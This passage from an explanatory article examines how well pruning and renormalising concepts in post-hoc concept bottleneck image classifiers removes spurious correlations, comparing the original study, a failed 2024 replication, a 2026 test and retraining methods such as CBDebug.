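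The gains were smaller for PCBM-h, whose average accuracy rose from 0.657 to 0.672 with pruning and to 0.713 with renormalisation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had expected this, because the residual classifier may still use the dog in an image after a user has pruned the "dog" concept from the head.

The paper describes the set-up inconsistently. The main text gives the backbone as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but an appendix gives it as a ResNet-18. One appendix lists 50 training images per class and a penalty strength of 0.002, and another lists 100 images and 0.05. The penalty affects how many concepts contribute to a class's score, and so how much a user can change that score by pruning one concept. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which settings produced the table.

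### The user study

In the MetaShift experiment, the researchers knew which concept to prune, but a user normally doesn't. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also asked 30 volunteers to edit models without telling them about the spurious correlation. The volunteers worked through nine scenarios, such as keyboards photographed with cats, with models that used text concept vectors from CLIP. For each scenario, they saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, then chose which concepts to remove. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

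On average, a volunteer removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. The table gives the accuracy on the affected class, averaged over the nine scenarios.

| Edit | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Random pruning | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Pruning by users | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Greedy pruning | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.824 | 0.856 |

Random pruning removed as many of the ten concepts as the user had. It lowered accuracy slightly, so the users' gain depended on which concepts they chose. Greedy pruning also removed the same number, each time choosing the concept whose removal helped accuracy most. It serves as an "oracle" because it uses information about the test images that a user wouldn't have. On the PCBM, the users achieved more than 80% of the gain from greedy pruning.

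Each of the 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average across the scenarios, and eight improved it in every scenario. The gains varied a lot between scenarios. The PCBM's accuracy on keyboards rose from 0.52 to 0.79, but its accuracy on paintings, which had appeared with lamps in training, rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

This study also reports accuracy over all five classes, so we can check whether the gains lowered accuracy on the other classes. With PCBM-h, user pruning raised keyboard accuracy by 26.8 points. If the other four classes had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by about a fifth of that, or 5.4 points. It rose by 4.7 points, from 0.764 to 0.811, so the other classes lost very little accuracy.

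The volunteers were machine-learning practitioners and researchers. The instructions also suggested removing concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. Deciding whether a visual pattern is irrelevant to melanoma requires medical training, unlike deciding whether a cat is irrelevant to a keyboard. The study doesn't show how well dermatologists would edit a model for skin lesions, or whether people without a background in machine learning would do as well on everyday objects.

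### The 2024 replication

Midavaine and colleagues repeated both experiments, and in their slides they marked the editing claim as not reproduced. On MetaShift, accuracy was 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning and 0.8638 after renormalisation. In their user study, pruning the concepts that users chose lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733, slightly below the 0.741 from random pruning. Even greedy pruning lowered it to 0.747.

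One likely reason for the MetaShift result is that editing had little room to improve the models, whose accuracy was already about as high as the 0.859 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached by fine-tuning on the test domain. The backbone may explain the difference from the original experiment, which used a network trained on ImageNet. The replication's code page, from the GitHub account dgcnz, gives a command that runs six scenarios with CLIP's ResNet-50. CLIP's broader training may have made tables easier to recognise without the objects that accompanied them in the training domain.

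The two experiments may also measure accuracy differently. The slides don't specify whether accuracy covers all five classes or only the affected one. If it covers all five, a gain of 9.3 points on one class would appear as a gain of about 1.9 points. That is still about 90 times the gain that Midavaine and colleagues found for pruning, so averaging over classes alone can't explain the difference between the results.

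A change this small suggests that the pruned weights were small compared with the others. If "dog" had held half of the weight for "table", removing it and doubling the rest should have changed many predictions. If it had held only 1%, pruning would have had little effect, since renormalisation would have multiplied the other weights by just 1.01. A PCBM can easily spread its weight over many concepts. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) report in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that the replication's PCBM for CIFAR-10 had about 500 non-zero weights for ten classes, or about 50 per class.

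The user study needs another explanation, because its edits changed accuracy by eight or nine points. Greedy pruning, in which no person chooses the concepts, raised accuracy by 12 points in the original study but lowered it by 7.5 in the replication. The two studies' models therefore seem to have differed before any volunteer edited them. In the replication, the concepts with the largest weights were probably more useful on the test images, so removing three or four of them lowered accuracy.

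The missing details make it hard to find the exact cause. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the replication on their code page as a very detailed study, but the page has no command for the editing experiments. The replicators couldn't publish their user study data because of European privacy law.

### A further test in 2026

Bénard and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment on six MetaShift scenarios. Their linear model used CLIP's cosine similarities as concept scores and was limited to about ten concepts per class. Pruning lowered its average accuracy over all five classes from 0.850 to 0.781. They did not try renormalisation.

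The loss was largest for beds. After training on beds with cats, the model recognised 78% of beds with dogs. After Bénard and colleagues pruned "cat", it recognised none, while the other four classes stayed the same or improved slightly. They conclude that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut.

If a model needed a cat in the image to recognise a bed, I would not expect it to recognise 78% of the beds with dogs, unless dogs also raised its "cat" score.

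Part of the loss may also come from the imbalance that renormalisation is meant to correct. CLIP's cosines for a concept typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so a positive weight on "cat" raises the score for "bed" in every photograph, even those without a cat. Pruning that weight lowers the "bed" score in every photograph, and another class may then score higher even when the remaining concepts indicate a bed. Raising the intercept for "bed" would show how much of the loss comes from this.

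Bénard and colleagues also tested a non-linear head, which adds up a separate curve for each concept instead of a weighted score. Pruning did less harm to this head, but it still lowered average accuracy, which it was meant to improve, from 0.848 to 0.831. Accuracy on beds with dogs fell from 0.87 to 0.82.

Another of their experiments shows that removing concepts that look irrelevant can greatly lower accuracy on images like those used in training. In a linear model for CIFAR-10, they found 13 positive weights on clearly irrelevant concepts, such as "ruminant" for birds and "fender" for dogs. Setting these weights to zero lowered accuracy from 0.964 to 0.851. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the weights may have reflected patterns that would fail elsewhere.

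### Why pruning can leave the shortcut in place

Even when a user prunes the right concept, overlapping concept vectors can carry the same information. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a trained model. Suppose the vectors are c_dog = (1, 0) and c_fur = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, and each concept has a weight of 0.5 for "table". An embedding that points exactly along the dog direction, f = (1, 0), scores 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "fur". It adds

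0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

to the total for "table". Pruning "dog" leaves 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Renormalisation then doubles the weight on "fur" to 1, and the dog adds 0.8. The list of weights no longer includes "dog", but the dog has almost as much influence as before.

This seems to conflict with the original experiment, where renormalisation helped on average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the improvement to restoring the balance between classes. To see how that can outweigh the overlap, suppose there is a third concept, "tabletop", whose vector is at right angles to the other two and whose weight is also 0.5. Suppose too that the strongest rival class always has a total of 0.7. The table compares an image of a dog without a table to an image of a table without a dog.

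| Edit | Total for "table", dog alone | Total for "table", table alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pruned | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Renormalised | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Before editing, the model mistakes the dog for a table and misses the real table. Pruning corrects only the first mistake. Renormalisation multiplies the remaining weights by 1.5, which corrects both mistakes but also restores part of the dog's influence. Whether renormalisation helps in practice depends on how much of the remaining weight belongs to concepts like "tabletop" and how much to concepts like "fur".

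The choice of test images in MetaShift makes it hard to judge whether editing removes the spurious correlation. In eight of the ten original scenarios, the object shown with the class changed from a dog to a cat, or from a cat to a dog, between training and test. A cat on a table also scores high for "fur", so an edit that strengthens "fur" could improve accuracy by strengthening the shortcut. This can't explain the 18-point gains from renormalisation in each of the two scenarios where the object changed from books to an animal. Testing the other eight models on images of tables without animals would show whether the edit had reduced their reliance on animals.

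### Removing the concept's direction

Since the vectors overlap, a weight of zero on "dog" doesn't cancel the dog's influence. To cancel it, the weight has to offset what the other concepts contribute along the dog direction. With projection scores, that requires

w_dog = − sum over the other concepts of w_i (c_i · c_dog) / ‖c_i‖²

In the two-concept example, this gives −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. The dog embedding then adds −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 to the total for "table". Like pruning, this edit needs no images.

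It has the same effect on the class as removing the dog direction from every embedding before scoring:

f′ = f − (f · c_dog / ‖c_dog‖²) c_dog

Changing the weight affects only one class, while changing the embedding affects all of them, including any class for which dogs are real evidence. For PCBM-h, changing the embedding has the advantage of also preventing the residual classifier from using the dog direction.

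Both versions depend on the concept vector. If c_dog captures only part of how the backbone represents dogs, the edit leaves the rest in the embedding. If it also captures something useful, such as indoor settings, the edit removes that too. A reader could also take the weight of −0.4 to mean that dogs count against tables, when their net effect is zero. Neither Yuksekgonul and colleagues nor Bénard and colleagues tested this edit, so its effect on accuracy in the MetaShift scenarios is unknown.

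### Retraining after removal

Another option is to remove the unwanted concepts and retrain the model. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons why removal alone can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones, as "fur" does in the illustration. Or the model may have relied on the removed concepts so heavily that it can't classify well without them, as may have happened with the beds.

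Bénard and colleagues compared removal with retraining on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water. The researchers kept only concepts that describe birds, such as "gull-like body", and dropped those that describe backgrounds, such as "harbor". The table gives accuracy before the change and after retraining the head on the bird concepts.

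| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, before | 0.997 | 0.612 | 0.883 | 0.221 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.996 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.352 |
| Non-linear, before | 0.996 | 0.580 | 0.893 | 0.349 |
| Non-linear, retrained | 0.989 | 0.681 | 0.827 | 0.413 |

Retraining helped with both unfamiliar combinations, but the background still had a large effect. If the linear model had not relied on the background, it would have recognised landbirds equally well on land and on water. Retraining on bird concepts reduced the gap between the two from 38 to 25 points for landbirds and from 66 to 42 points for waterbirds, so it removed only about a third of the background's effect. The scores for concepts like "gull-like body" probably respond to water as well as to gulls. CLIP often gives unfaithful scores of this kind.

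Removing the background concepts without retraining worked much worse. The non-linear model then recognised 98% of landbirds on water but only 36% of waterbirds on water, because it predicted "landbird" far too often. The linear model's average accuracy over the four groups fell to 0.500. Bénard and colleagues call it a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the familiar combinations of bird and background and zero on the others. To get those results, the model would have to sort the images perfectly by background. A model that always gave the same answer would get one kind of bird right on both backgrounds, so the table may contain an error.

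Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, goes further than dropping concepts by changing the training data so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the class. It has three steps before retraining.

1. Label the images. The model's own scores for the unwanted concepts serve as labels for every training image.
2. Reweight the images. A classifier learns to tell the real pairs of concept scores and classes from pairs in which the classes have been shuffled. If it gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets a weight of η/(1 − η).
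3. Augment the images. The method alters images that fit the unwanted pattern, for instance by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

For example, suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 5 on water and 45 on land. After shuffling, each combination would have about 25 images. An ideal classifier would give a waterbird on water a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land a weight of 25/5 = 5. Each combination then has a weighted count of 25, so the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

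Reweighting can't work if a combination never occurs in the training data. In the original MetaShift experiment, every training image of a table also contained a dog, so there were no images of tables without dogs to give more weight to. Augmentation can help by creating images that break the pattern. It also helps when only a few such images exist, because giving them very large weights makes training unstable.

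Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on PCBMs and on PIP-Net, a network that uses typical image patches as its concepts. They report that it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model. This is the best result so far for removing a spurious correlation from this kind of model, but the method depends on accurate concept scores. If gulls raise the "water" score, the method will treat photographs of gulls on land as if they showed water and weight them incorrectly.

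Retraining also requires training data, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed no images for their edits. Retraining a PCBM can still take little computation. The backbone is frozen, so a user who has kept the training embeddings can fit a new head to the remaining concepts without running the backbone again. Augmented images must be run through the backbone, and a hospital that received the model without its training data could neither refit the head nor augment the images.
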